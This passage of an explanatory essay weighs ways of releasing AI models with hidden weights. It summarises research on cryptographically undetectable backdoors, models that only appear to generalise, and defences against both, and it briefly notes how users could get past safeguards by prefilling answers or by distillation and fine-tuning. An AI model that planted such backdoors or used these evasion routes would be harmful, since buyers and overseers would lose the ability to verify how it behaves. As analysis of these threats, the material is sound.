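The table compares these routes with publishing the weights openly. The last row uses the earlier estimate for a language model with a trillion parameters.

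| Route | What a determined recipient can get | What the developer must trust | Slowdown | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The weights | Every recipient | None | In wide use |
| Hosted service | Answers, within limits | Its own security | None from the protection itself | In wide use |
| Encrypted file | The weights, with a key | Every key holder | About five times longer to load in the 32-billion-parameter test | Prototype |
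| Confidential computing | Answers, or the weights with physical access | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | 1–3% at best, 30–40% at worst | On sale |
| Obfuscated program | Unlimited answers | Unproven mathematical assumptions | Billions of years per token | Theory only |

### What recipients could still do

Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop people from sharing copies of the program. It also wouldn't limit how often they ran it, unless the program needed something from outside, such as a blockchain record. People could also do harm with ordinary answers, since a fraudster may need only polite, well-written emails, and a rule that blocked those would block legitimate ones too.

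Obfuscation would, however, prevent users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is the usual method. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to improve its answers on new examples, and users of an obfuscated program would have no access to the original weights. This is the strongest safety argument for releasing a capable model in obfuscated form instead of publishing its weights.

Users could still build software around the program to rewrite prompts, pick the best of a hundred answers, or give the model tools and let it work through a long task. If the program continued any text one token at a time, a user could write the first words of a forbidden answer and let the model finish it. To prevent this, the developer would have to obfuscate the whole conversation system, so that users could submit only questions. Users could also distil the program into an ordinary model and then fine-tune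 that model. Distillation is easier with a local copy than with a hosted service.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Recipients of a hidden model couldn't study how it works or correct its faults. They would have to judge it by its answers, which may not reveal what the developer has put inside.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has added a backdoor, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

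One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The modified classifier checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. No efficient test that uses only queries can find an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who read the code couldn't find one either, but might notice the signature check. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built such backdoors for image classifiers, hiding the signature in tiny changes to the pixels.

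Their other main construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for a simple network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron multiplies the input by random weights and takes the cosine of the result. The company chooses the random weights so that adding one secret list of numbers to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

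Suppose two neurons have angles of 0° and 120°, so their cosines are 1 and −0.5. With output weights of 2 and 1, the score is 1.5 and the bank approves the loan. The secret change adds 180° to each angle, so the cosines become −1 and 0.5 and the score becomes −1.5. The weights look random to any efficient test if certain lattice problems are hard. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to find the secret list and use it on other inputs.

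Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought iO alone was not strong enough to hide a backdoor from someone with the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to do it by combining iO with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. They add the backdoor while the network is in circuit form, just before obfuscating it.

The backdoor circuit contains a 256-bit string, T. It looks for a 128-bit seed in the least significant bits of the input and runs the generator on it. If the result is T, and the input also contains a valid signature, the backdoor opens. The company knows the right seed because it used that seed to make T. The argument that nobody can detect this has two steps:

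1. Replace T with a truly random 256-bit string. Nobody can efficiently notice the change, because the generator's outputs look random.
2. Remove the backdoor. The generator has at most 2^128 different outputs, so a random 256-bit string is almost certainly not one of them. No seed can then open the backdoor, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one. If the two circuits have the same size, iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

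The signature covers the rest of the input, so someone who sees one triggered input can't reuse its seed and signature on a different input. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding the trigger in the wording of a prompt.

The argument compares a backdoored model with an honest model that its developer has also obfuscated. Today, a buyer who received an obfuscated network would have reason to be suspicious, because ordinary networks aren't obfuscated. If developers routinely obfuscated their models to protect them, obfuscation would no longer be a warning sign.

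Even when the weights are published, users may be unable to detect a backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) hide backdoors in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. The trainer picks the table together with a secret list of whole numbers, so that multiplying each row by the list, entry by entry, and adding the results gives nearly zero. For example, if one row is (0.50, 0.31, −0.80) and the secret list is (1, 1, 1), adding the list to an input changes that row's result by only 0.01. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for two quite different inputs, which could help someone evade a security system.

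Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more. The proof depends on this special first layer and on limits to how much later layers can enlarge or shrink differences. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) pursue similar aims for pretrained image classifiers, with weaker guarantees.

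### Models that only appear to work

A dishonest developer could also sell a model that works only on its training data. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, prove that this can be impossible to detect if iO and a type of digital signature exist. They describe one model that is right on every valid input and another that is right on the training data but no better than random guessing on everything else. No efficient method can tell them apart with more than two-thirds accuracy, even with the training data and the complete code.

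The proof depends on the tester being unable to obtain new inputs. Each valid input contains a signature that the tester can check but not produce, and the obfuscated code reveals nothing about how the model treats signatures the tester hasn't seen. A tester with new inputs would expose the fraud almost immediately.

The result therefore matters most where new data is expensive. Moitra and colleagues give the example of a drug company that publishes a model for choosing between treatments, which nobody can check without another large clinical study. Anyone can write new questions for a general-purpose language model, so a developer couldn't easily pass off a useless one as capable. Fresh tests help much less against a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input.

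### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A recipient who has the weights might fine-tune the model a little to disable any backdoor it might contain. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this may not work. They prove that a developer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. The rewritten network computes the same function after a change to any single weight, so gradient descent finds no small adjustment that makes a difference.

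Another method is to run the model several times on each input, adding different random noise each time, and average the model's outputs. This can work if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But a developer who expects this defence can design a backdoor that needs a larger change or still works despite the noise. Too much noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

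*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids running the model on the suspicious input. The paper explains the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 10 and the user wants 7 + 8, which the program might get wrong. The user picks a random number, say 6, and uses the program to compute 7 + 6, which is 3, and 8 − 6, which is 2. The user then has the program add 3 + 2 and gets 5, the correct answer. The three calculations are all correct together at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

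The method needs only queries, so it would also work on an obfuscated model. But it requires the correct answers to follow a pattern that lets the user combine answers to random questions into the one they want. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple logical functions such as shallow decision trees. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models, but nobody has found a similar pattern for general language tasks.

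Developers could also give recipients evidence about how they trained a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest a cryptographic proof that the developer ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers that the recipient supplied or helped to generate. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than training alone. The approach is also better suited to a recipient who is buying computing power than to one who relies on the developer's expertise to design the training.

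A simpler option is for an independent auditor to inspect the original weights. An auditor who also received the obfuscator's random choices could repeat the obfuscation and confirm that it produced the same file. This would catch a backdoor that the developer added just before obfuscating the model, but not one that was already undetectable in the original weights.

### When would hiding the weights be worth it?

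Hidden weights would combine some benefits of hosting and open release. Users could keep their data on their own machines and continue using the model if the developer went out of business. The developer could keep its weights secret and make the safeguards harder to remove. But the developer couldn't withdraw the model or see how people used it, and users couldn't examine or adapt it. Open weights allow both, which helps outside researchers look for faults, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards.

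The benefit of secrecy also depends on which other models people can download. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, hiding a leading model's weights keeps its abilities out of openly modifiable models for only a few months, unless other developers also stop publishing theirs.

A few months of protection may be enough for a commercial developer, since a later attack on the obfuscation might do little harm once competitors have caught up. If the model has a dangerous ability, those months could allow time to prepare defences, but hosting the model would be a better way to use them. The developer can restrict access at first, watch for misuse, and relax the limits once similar models are freely available. A developer who releases an obfuscated program on the first day can't tighten the limits afterwards.

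Hiding the weights makes the most sense for a specialised model whose users can't send their data elsewhere, such as one that reads medical scans inside a hospital. Its outputs would offer little opportunity for misuse, and the hospital could test it on its own new scans. Obfuscation is still far too slow, so the practical choice today is confidential computing on a server that the developer trusts the hospital to guard.
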